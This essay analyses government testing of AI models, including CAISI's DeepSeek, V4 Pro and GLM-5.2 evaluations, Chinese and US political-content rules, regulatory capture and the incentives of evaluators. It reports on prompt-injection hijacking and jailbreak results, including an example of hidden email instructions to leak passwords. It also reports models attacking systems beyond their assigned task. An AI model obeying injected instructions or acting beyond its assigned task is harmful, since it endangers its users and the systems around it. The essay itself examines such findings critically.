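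CAISI also had a duty to promote American industry, and its successor still has that duty. NIST says the centre represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, and helps to ensure US dominance of international standards. CAISI's leaders therefore had good reason to welcome a bad result for DeepSeek. Outsiders can partly check whether this affected the measurements, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them.

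### What CAISI compared

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance in subjects such as hacking, programming, science and mathematics.

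| Subject | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Best US model against V3.1 | US model ahead on almost every benchmark |
| Cost | GPT-5-mini against V3.1 on 13 benchmarks | GPT-5-mini 35% cheaper on average |
| Hijacking | Malicious instructions hidden in an agent's simulated workplace | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to obey as leading US models |
| Jailbreaking | Openly malicious requests, worded to get around safeguards | R1-0528 answered 94%, US models 8% |
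| State narratives | 190 open questions about China | DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading narratives |

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored AI models, calls CAISI's evaluation a political "hit piece" and complains that it left out other downloadable models, such as Llama and Mistral. He overlooks gpt-oss, a downloadable OpenAI model that CAISI did test. But his complaint raises the useful question of how DeepSeek compared with gpt-oss rather than with the best American model.

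NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a late 2025 test of another Chinese model, lists many of the scores side by side. Five of its eight benchmarks show the pattern.

| Benchmark (% correct) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
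| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, so CAISI's main finding about performance is sound. But V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight, losing only on hacking, and it beat Opus 4 on three. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers would have had good reason to choose V3.1. NIST's statement that DeepSeek's models "lag behind U.S. models" is true of the best American model but not of American models in general.

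### How CAISI calculated the cost

CAISI's finding that DeepSeek cost more than the American model was surprising because DeepSeek had a reputation for being cheap. CAISI compared the total cost of doing the tasks instead of list prices. This is more useful because a model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it writes a lot or has to try again. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini, which matched or beat V3.1.

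Hartford says that CAISI gave no method for its cost figure. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* contradicts him, reporting that CAISI explained why it had paired V3.1 with a smaller American model and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. However, NIST summarised the result too broadly, stating in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models" when the figure beneath it compares one DeepSeek model with one American model.

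### Testing downloaded models for security

Attackers hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email telling it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Daily Security Review reports that in one set of tests in CAISI's simulated workplace, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model sent none.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, not through DeepSeek's own service. It couldn't do the same with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose makers don't release the weights. A company that hosts its own model can add filters that block dangerous requests, but a downloaded model doesn't include them. The gap between 94% and 8% in the jailbreaking test may therefore reflect differences in filters as well as in the models. This is still the right comparison for a business choosing between a downloaded DeepSeek model and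 a subscription to GPT-5. It is less useful for judging which developer trained its model better or how safe DeepSeek's app is.

Hartford's strongest point is that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to servers in China, while running the downloaded model sends nothing to DeepSeek. He accuses NIST of blurring this difference by counting downloads as evidence of a spreading national security risk. However, he devotes much of his essay to rebutting a claim about hidden spyware that NIST didn't make in its findings. A downloaded model that follows malicious instructions in emails is a danger to its user even if it sends no data to China.

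Promptfoo, an American security firm, had also reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek was easy to jailbreak, according to The Washington Times (2025). The evidence on hijacking is less consistent. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) reports that attackers hijacked the older DeepSeek-V3 less often than OpenAI's GPT-4o. CAISI tested newer models from both companies, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the gap depends on which generation of models a tester picks.

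### Chinese state narratives

CAISI's 190 questions covered Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. Ticong reports that in one set of results, V3.1 agreed with misleading party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. NIST's "four times as many" is a fair summary of the Chinese figures, but the difference in English was smaller.

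Independent tests mostly support the finding that Chinese models favour their government's positions. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes a 2026 study in the journal PNAS Nexus that asked nine models 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for the Western models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all six Chinese models failed a ten-point test on Taiwan's status. DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both English and Chinese.

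These tests gave conflicting results on the effect of language. CAISI's later test of Kimi K2 Thinking found that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a test of 50 questions in English, Chinese and Finnish. But NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that five Chinese models behaved almost identically in English and Mandarin when tested on ten false claims. With only ten claims, NewsGuard could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also tested specific falsehoods from Chinese state media, while CAISI covered a broader range of talking points.

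How people run the model may matter even more. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics and measured how far each model's answers differed from those of mostly Western models. DeepSeek-R1 stood out, but the version Amazon hosts on its cloud service did not. This seems to conflict with Ticong's conclusion that the censorship is "baked into the model", since Amazon started from a model DeepSeek had released.

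There is better evidence that at least some of the bias is in the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports an internal feature in DeepSeek-R1, and another in Alibaba's Qwen3, linked to agreement with the Chinese government. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. Amazon may have added instructions or made other changes that mask the bias, but the audit doesn't establish whether it did. Some developers also censor answers on their servers. In the Taiwan test, one service returned an error for several questions, including whether Taiwan is a country, so no answer from the model reached the user.

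Hartford also objects that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. CAISI asked the American models its questions about China, but a test made up only of Chinese narratives can't show which country's models are more political overall. It can only show whether DeepSeek repeats more of those narratives than the American models do, which appears to be true.

### What the phrase "adversary AI" adds

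When NIST announced the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The 19 benchmarks did not measure whether a model's maker was an adversary or how relying on foreign models would affect a country.

Lutnick's conclusion that depending on foreign AI is dangerous also doesn't follow from the performance scores. If DeepSeek's models had been the best in the world, he would hardly have called it safe to depend on them, and the risk of dependence would probably have been greater. The security results support a warning about these models, but not about French or Canadian ones, which are also foreign to Americans.

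A later incident shows why a model's nationality is a poor substitute for testing. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use an American model in its defence, but the model's safeguards got in the way. It turned to a Chinese open model, which proved much more useful, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A model that answers dangerous-looking requests does worse in a jailbreaking test, but it can help someone trying to understand an attack.

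### The 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of a new DeepSeek model on 1 May 2026, without a quotation from Lutnick or any mention of "adversary AI". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes the model as the most capable Chinese one CAISI had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested a gap of about two months.

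CAISI committed itself to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which stopped it from dropping any on which DeepSeek did well. To check that it was running the model properly, it also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. It then combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

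p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model's chance of solving a task is 50% when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and rises as its ability increases. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of solving, V4 Pro's odds are about one to three, a 25% chance.

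This method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, but V4 Pro was much better at some subjects than others.

| Benchmark (% correct) | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (programming) | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92 | 97 |

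V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks. But CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, so the three mathematics tests together counted as much as the single test of abstract reasoning. If CAISI had used only the nine benchmarks in its summary, the first three in the table would have carried half the weight. The full calculation used 16 benchmarks, so their actual share was probably smaller. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

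These choices make the gap look larger than a simple average would, but they are easy to defend. The best models score above 90% on the mathematics tests, so those tests can't separate them well. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so DeepSeek is less likely to have trained on them. The eight-month figure is a reasonable estimate for a mix of work that includes a lot of hacking and programming, but it isn't useful to someone who needs a model for mathematics.

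#### The cost result reversed

In 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in the comparison because CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the short piece of text by which developers charge.

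The list prices help explain this range. V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million new tokens read and $3.48 per million written, while GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. On a task that involves reading 100,000 new tokens and writing 10,000, V4 Pro would cost 21 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 12 cents. With 10,000 read and 100,000 written, V4 Pro would cost 37 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 46 cents. A tester could therefore make either model look cheaper by choosing which tasks to run.

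If anything, CAISI's selection rule favoured the American side, because it removed the expensive American models. NIST published the unwelcome result as one of its three key findings, which is good evidence that CAISI's staff could report a result that didn't suit the 2025 message of American dominance.

#### What CAISI left out and added

The May evaluation of V4 Pro contains no results on security or state narratives, the two subjects behind the strongest warnings about DeepSeek in 2025. It is also much shorter than the 2025 report, which was 69 pages long (Mireles, 2025, *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek*). NIST published the token prices and its reason for choosing the American model, so readers can still check the cost comparison.

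CAISI tested security again in July, when it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks ever succeeded against it, so evidently not every Chinese model shares the weakness to hijacking that CAISI had found in DeepSeek. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to help build working attacks when the task had no obviously malicious purpose. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

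CAISI was also more open in this report about the difference between hosted and downloaded models. In the security tests, it ran the American models with their public safeguards on and added no safeguards to the Chinese models. It warned that tests through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results. For the mathematics benchmarks, it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A tester who wanted Z.ai to look bad could have left out the prompt without many readers noticing.

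CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. In hacking, its closest match was only four months older.

### China's tests of political content

CAISI was looking for bias that Chinese law effectively requires. Since August 2023, China's rules for generative AI have required companies that offer services to the public there to uphold "core socialist values". In February 2024, a national standards committee published TC260-003, a document with detailed requirements that include a test, with pass marks, for compliance with this rule. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 builds on that document.

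Under the 2024 requirements, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Some are common concerns elsewhere, such as discrimination and copyright infringement, while others are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image. The company must also have questions the model should refuse and questions it should answer.

| Questions | Requirement |
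|---|---|
| General sample of at least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss China at all. Some of the questions the model should answer are about China's political system and history, so it has to learn acceptable answers to them. This may help explain why Chinese models sometimes give the official line when a refusal would seem easier.

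The company can run the tests itself or hire an assessor, and it submits the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A service that fails can't lawfully open to the public, and the authorities can order a company to correct or shut down an existing one. Because companies can write their own question banks, they can also train on the questions, much as developers elsewhere can train for a benchmark. This is riskier because the regulator's officials can ask the model their own questions.

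The rules don't cover services that are unavailable to the public in China. DeepSeek could therefore release a less restricted model abroad, but it would have to train and maintain two versions. Using one is cheaper and avoids the risk that the foreign version will circulate in China. So Chinese rules can shape a model's answers in other countries without any order to export propaganda.

### The American order on ideological neutrality

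President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025, the day his administration published the AI Action Plan. Under the order, language models that federal agencies buy must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

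The order's main example of ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and the Founding Fathers. The principle applies to bias from any direction, but a company reading the order would learn much more about which left-wing answers might lose it a contract than about which right-wing answers might.

| | China's content rules | US neutrality order |
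|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI services open to the public in China | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| Standard | Official list of unacceptable content | Truthfulness and political neutrality |
| Judge | The company or its assessor, then the regulator | The agency buying the model |
| Pass mark | Numerical | None |
| Result of failure | No lawful public service | Loss of the contract and possible removal costs |

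The order doesn't create a standard test. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 relies mainly on vendor documents, such as system cards and acceptable use policies, and on a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including test results. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

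The Chinese system is far more coercive because it controls what the whole public can use. An American company that fails to satisfy an agency can still sell the same model to everyone else, and the order doesn't require the company to agree with the government. However, the lack of a pass mark gives American officials more discretion. A vendor can't prove its neutrality by reaching a published score, so it may avoid any answer that could annoy the current administration. If it sells one version to all its customers, people outside the government could get the same cautious answers.

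### How a political motive can coexist with accurate scores

Suppose the American and Chinese governments each write 190 questions about falsehoods the other promotes, and use them to test models from both countries. Each might find that the other country's models repeat more of these falsehoods than its own models do. Each could report every answer accurately and still tell the public nothing about how models handle the falsehoods it promotes itself. The bias would come from each government's choice of questions.

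Scores are harder to distort when outsiders can repeat the test. DeepSeek had published its weights, so CAISI risked embarrassment if it invented a low score on a public benchmark. The private benchmarks give less protection against distortion, and the 12-fold difference in hijacking is harder to check than the programming scores. The narrative test fell in between, because outsiders couldn't rerun CAISI's questions but could write their own. Most who did found a similar bias.

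The summary is the easiest part of an evaluation for politicians to influence, because they need only choose which comparison to put first. NIST's 2025 announcement opened by saying that DeepSeek lagged in adoption. Yet Ticong reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 received 97.5 million requests in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open model received in its first month. DeepSeek may well have lagged on other measures, but the same evaluation contained evidence for a headline less flattering to American models.

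## Why government evaluators may withhold or soften findings

The US testing centre risked little when it criticised DeepSeek. The Chinese company had no influence over the centre's budget or leadership, and it couldn't cut off access to models that anyone could download. An American developer can complain to the White House, hire away the centre's staff or decline to share its next model. Officials who test American models may be strict because they fear blame for a disaster, but they also have reasons to soften their findings or say nothing.

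### Capture

George Stigler gave the best-known explanation of lenient regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, because a few firms with a lot at stake will lobby harder than a large public whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule brings each of five firms $20 million and costs each of 100 million people $2. The public loses $200 million, twice what the firms gain, but hardly anyone will lobby to save $2.

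As evidence, Stigler examined the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers had more trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

The AI industry can capture government evaluators without bribing them, because an official may hope to work for the industry later or may come to share its outlook after years of dealing mainly with its staff.

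### Why honest officials may keep quiet

In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), the economist Clare Leaver argued that officials can be too lenient even if they want to serve the public and expect nothing from industry, because they also care about their reputation for competence. In her model, an official with imperfect information about a regulated firm makes a tough or generous decision. The firm, which knows the truth about itself, then decides whether to complain. Outsiders can't judge the official's competence directly, so they treat a justified complaint as a sign of incompetence.

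Firms will complain about unfairly tough decisions and show that the official was wrong, but they will keep quiet about undeservedly generous ones. An official who is unsure can therefore protect their reputation by being generous. Leaver calls this "minimal squawk" behaviour because the official is trying to avoid complaints.

A simplified version for AI testing shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a tester thinks a model is dangerous with probability q. If the tester publishes a warning and the model is harmless, the developer will prove it, so publishing carries a 1 − q chance of embarrassment. If the tester keeps quiet about a dangerous model, the mistake comes out only if an accident or another tester reveals it, which has probability d. Keeping quiet therefore carries a q × d chance of embarrassment. A tester who cares only about reputation will publish when

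1 − q < q × d

which is the same as q > 1 / (1 + d).

| Chance that a hidden danger comes to light (d) | How sure the tester must be before publishing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% |

Suppose a tester is 80% sure that a model is dangerous, and d, the chance that keeping quiet about a real danger later embarrasses the tester, is 5%. Publishing then carries a 20% chance of embarrassment, and keeping quiet carries only a 4% chance. A tester who wants to avoid embarrassment will keep quiet, even though silence is four times as likely as publishing to be the wrong decision.

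Officials can be too strict at one time and too lenient at another. They have reason to issue warnings if they expect an accident that people will trace back to them. If the danger is hard to observe, or another agency would take the blame, they have more reason to worry about the developer complaining.

Leaver tested her theory on the state commissions that regulate American electricity prices, whose members serve terms of different lengths. Longer terms should make regulation worse if the main problem is capture, because firms have more time to build a relationship with an official, but should improve it if the main problem is fear of complaints, because an official who doesn't soon need a new appointment has less to lose from a quarrel. She found that longer terms were associated with more frequent price reviews and lower household bills, which fits the explanation that officials fear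 complaints.

States that choose long terms may also differ in other ways that affect prices. An electricity company's costs are easier to check than an AI model's dangers, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI testers. But it shows that capture isn't the only plausible explanation for a lenient agency.

### Dependence on companies for models and staff

Government testers rely on a developer's goodwill for their most revealing tests. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but only the developer can provide it before release or with its safeguards removed. The American centre gets this access under voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked a report could share less next time without making a threat. But the developer could then no longer advertise that the government had tested its latest model. The reporting on the centre contains no example of a developer reducing access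 in response to a report.

The people best able to test advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them. Transformer reports that the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, which tries to make models do what people intend. Such staff know where to look for weaknesses, but some may hope to return to the industry.

*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times in June 2026, describes talks in which OpenAI and other companies urged the administration to preserve the centre's power. OpenAI also publicly called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities.

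OpenAI's support for the centre doesn't show that the centre had been lenient. An industry that had captured its evaluator would probably support it, but a company might also support a competent public tester to reassure its customers. OpenAI may also have preferred civilian scientists it already knew to intelligence officials who might delay its products.

### Governments that want their industry to win

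The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that America is in a race for superintelligence and "We intend to win it". A government with this aim may not want its own scientists to report that a leading American model is dangerous, especially if foreign buyers can read the report.

The centre also belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote economic growth. Two people familiar with talks in the House Science Committee told Transformer that some members had considered moving the centre to another department, partly because this purpose could conflict with safety.

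Former and current officials have accused another part of the department of giving in to such a conflict. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, four people familiar with export enforcement say dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped. One source says the department dropped cases after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, and others say investigators grew frustrated and began taking cases to the FBI. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the allegations that he interfered "completely false". The accusations are anonymous and don't concern the testing centre, so they are weak evidence about how it behaves.

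### How the American centre went quiet

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026, and the White House forced him out four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. It is reasonable to object to a former employee of one developer running tests on its competitors, but Hindustan Times reports that some officials thought the dispute was the real reason for his removal.

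Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official indicated everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, NIST, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in November.

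If Leaver is right, people in such insecure jobs will try hard to avoid complaints. Her theory is about complaints from companies, but the centre's directors had more reason to fear the White House.

#### The end of public reports

White House officials had the centre remove an announcement in May about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hindustan Times. In early June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The centre continued to test models and advise other agencies. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that under the order's classified testing, developers will probably learn how their own models scored, but the public won't.

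Security can justify withholding some results, but the halt also seems to have been part of a struggle over who controls testing. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and thought the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing. Industry capture is a weaker explanation, because OpenAI was then asking the administration to preserve the centre's power, though it may have cared more about keeping testers it knew than about public reports.

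The instruction was supposed to last while officials carried out the order. They finished the order's testing framework by early August, but an Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 8 November still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

The centre still published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in July, after officials had told it to stop. In late 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its best-known assessments since then have all been of Chinese models. Each may be accurate, but someone who relied on them would learn very little about the weaknesses of American models.

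The centre's unpublished findings don't seem to have had much influence either. Transformer reports that the centre apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the government's June order took it offline, and that Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. The outcome depended more on a contest among senior officials and business leaders with influence over the president. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. NDTV notes that the named participants included the Commerce Department but not the centre.

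#### Questions from Congress

ABC News reported that Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped. That month, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of how it limits access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they argued an unpredictable process could push customers towards Chinese models.

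Members of Congress may struggle to get answers from the Commerce Department. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 16 October that his department hadn't formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, and gave him until 6 November to respond, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint covers the whole department and doesn't mention its AI testing centre. As a member of the minority party, she can't force the department to reply. Without answers, Congress can't tell whether the centre has found nothing alarming or found something it may not publish.

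The government renamed the centre CAISSI in the autumn, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term. It had already dropped "safety" from the name in 2025. Staff can infer from a new name what their superiors care about.

### Closer ties to the White House

Two former government officials told ABC News anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. They did not say that anyone had changed a finding. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. The account is plausible after the events of May and June, but its sources no longer work for the government.

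Critics fear that political officials could alter the centre's findings or play them down to please the technology industry. Informal arrangements make this harder to detect because a spoken request to drop a paragraph leaves no record. Staff who expect such a request may leave the paragraph out of the first draft.

Others think closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer puts this year's total nearer $15 million because the centre also has a $10 million loan spread over two years, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Together, the comparisons imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million.

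Congress sets the centre's basic budget, so the White House can't increase it on its own. According to Transformer, a bill to make the centre permanent would raise its funding to only $20 million, the most that a House spending limit allows. Political support can still bring in some money, though, because the loan came from a fund that the executive branch manages.

The stronger argument for closer ties is that they could give the centre more influence. The centre had little effect on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models, and its findings can't protect anyone if officials ignore them. But closer ties would mainly benefit people inside the government. If the reports remain secret, the public still won't know what the centre found or whether anyone softened the findings.

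### How Britain's institute compares

UK AISI depends on developers to share unreleased models voluntarily, and it can't block a release. In a 2024 description of its approach, it said it would publish only a selection of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. These exceptions are reasonable, but a developer can use a broad definition of "proprietary" to keep an awkward result private.

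The British government's published memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic are general statements of cooperation that don't specify who may see a draft report or how long a developer may delay it. METR's agreement with OpenAI, which required approval from the company's legal and communications staff, shows how much control a developer can get in return for access. UK AISI may have better terms, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

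The institute has nevertheless published bad news about important American models. In September 2026, it reported on tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In simulations, the model attacked systems outside its assigned task more often than OpenAI's previous model did. The institute published this even though it relies on OpenAI for access. OpenAI had begun offering Astra to customers earlier that month, so the first buyers did not have the report.

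Other British findings reach the public through the developers' system cards. Transformer notes that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable include no such findings credited to the American centre. The centre may still have found something, because the developers decide what goes into their cards. They can also make a finding less prominent, as Simula's reviewers said Anthropic did with UK AISI's result on Mythos 5.

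More money and more than three times as many staff probably help the British institute. It also has less of a national industry to protect, since most of the developers it tests are American. The American centre is in a similar position when it tests DeepSeek. An equally unfavourable report on a model from London-based Google DeepMind would be better evidence that the institute is independent.

The British government also has commercial aims, and it decides what the institute looks for. In February 2025, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day.

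### The shortage of expertise

Guha and colleagues consider the main weakness of public bodies as evaluators to be a lack of AI expertise and resources. In their comparison, public bodies do well at choosing representative tasks, covering the whole market and disclosing results, because they are supposed to serve the public. These bodies do badly at writing test questions, designing the procedure and choosing what to measure.

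The American centre has nearly the opposite problem. Its technical staff are widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington, according to Transformer, but the centre has mostly stopped disclosing results. Guha and colleagues mostly had less specialised bodies in mind, so their assessment of expertise may not fit this centre. Their assumption about disclosure is more doubtful, because a duty to serve the public doesn't lead to open reports if political superiors can forbid them.

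Expertise also affects how willing testers are to publish. In the simplified model above, when d is only 5%, a tester who is 97% sure of a danger will still publish, but one who is 80% sure will not. Agents are especially hard to test with confidence. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and that testers who don't examine every step can miss a serious mistake. A developer that holds the full record could easily dispute such testers' conclusions.

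### The partnership with Scale AI

A centre with too few experts can work with a company that has more. Scale AI builds tests for governments and businesses and has long sold training data to AI developers. In February 2025, it announced a joint research agreement with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the first result, a benchmark called DualChem.

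DualChem contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to make a protein. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale gave the test to about 30 advanced models, which answered roughly half correctly. The best model reached about 67%. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it might be dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

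These results are unflattering to the developers, so the partnership hasn't obviously softened the finding. The government chose chemistry as the subject, so Scale couldn't pick the one that suited it best. But DualChem is a held-out test, so outsiders can't check its questions for errors or bias.

Scale has several interests in the outcome. It can sell more tests if officials think AI is dangerous, and its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that it "could easily go build this over and over again" in other subjects. It also has reason not to offend developers who buy its services. Meta, which competes with other model developers, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, four months after the partnership began. FedScoop reports scores only for the models as a group, so readers can't tell from them whether Meta's models did suspiciously well.

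Fenkell says the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. To do that independently, the centre needs enough experts of its own to find faults in a test its partner designed, and permission to publish what they find. FedScoop's account of DualChem quotes two of Scale's employees and nobody from the centre.

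## How far to believe each kind of evaluator

Scale AI, the developers and the government centres all have a stake in what they report, so ignoring every evaluator with a stake would leave few reports to use. A biased evaluator can still be informative if its reports on safe and unsafe models differ and the reader knows roughly the direction of its bias.

### How much a biased report should change a reader's mind

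Suppose 100 out of 200 AI models are safe. (All the numbers here are invented.) A company that wants to sell its models calls 95% of the safe ones "safe", but also 40% of the unsafe ones. A cautious agency calls only 70% of the safe models "safe", and 5% of the unsafe ones.

Before any report, each model has a 50% chance of being safe. After a report, that chance is the share of safe models among models that received the same report.

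| Report | Safe models | Unsafe models | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company says "safe" | 95 | 40 | 95/135, or 70% |
| Company says "unsafe" | 5 | 60 | 5/65, or 8% |
| Agency says "safe" | 70 | 5 | 70/75, or 93% |
| Agency says "unsafe" | 30 | 95 | 30/125, or 24% |

When the company calls a model safe, that is weak evidence, because it says the same about many unsafe models. It rarely calls a safe model unsafe, so that verdict is strong evidence. The agency is more convincing when it calls a model safe than when it calls one unsafe, because it rarely clears an unsafe model.

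Bayes' rule extends this to any starting belief:

odds of "safe" after the report = odds before × (chance of this report if the model is safe ÷ chance of it if the model is unsafe)

A "safe" verdict from the company multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and one from the agency multiplies them by 0.70/0.05, or 14. A reader who starts out thinking a model has a 20% chance of being safe (odds of one to four) should raise that to 37% after the company's verdict, or to 78% after the agency's.

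If the company says "safe" and the agency says "unsafe", a reader who began at 50% should end at 43%. Each evaluator has said what it usually says, so the reader has learned little. This calculation assumes that the two make mistakes independently. An agency that relied on the company's test results would add less information.

### Findings against an evaluator's interest

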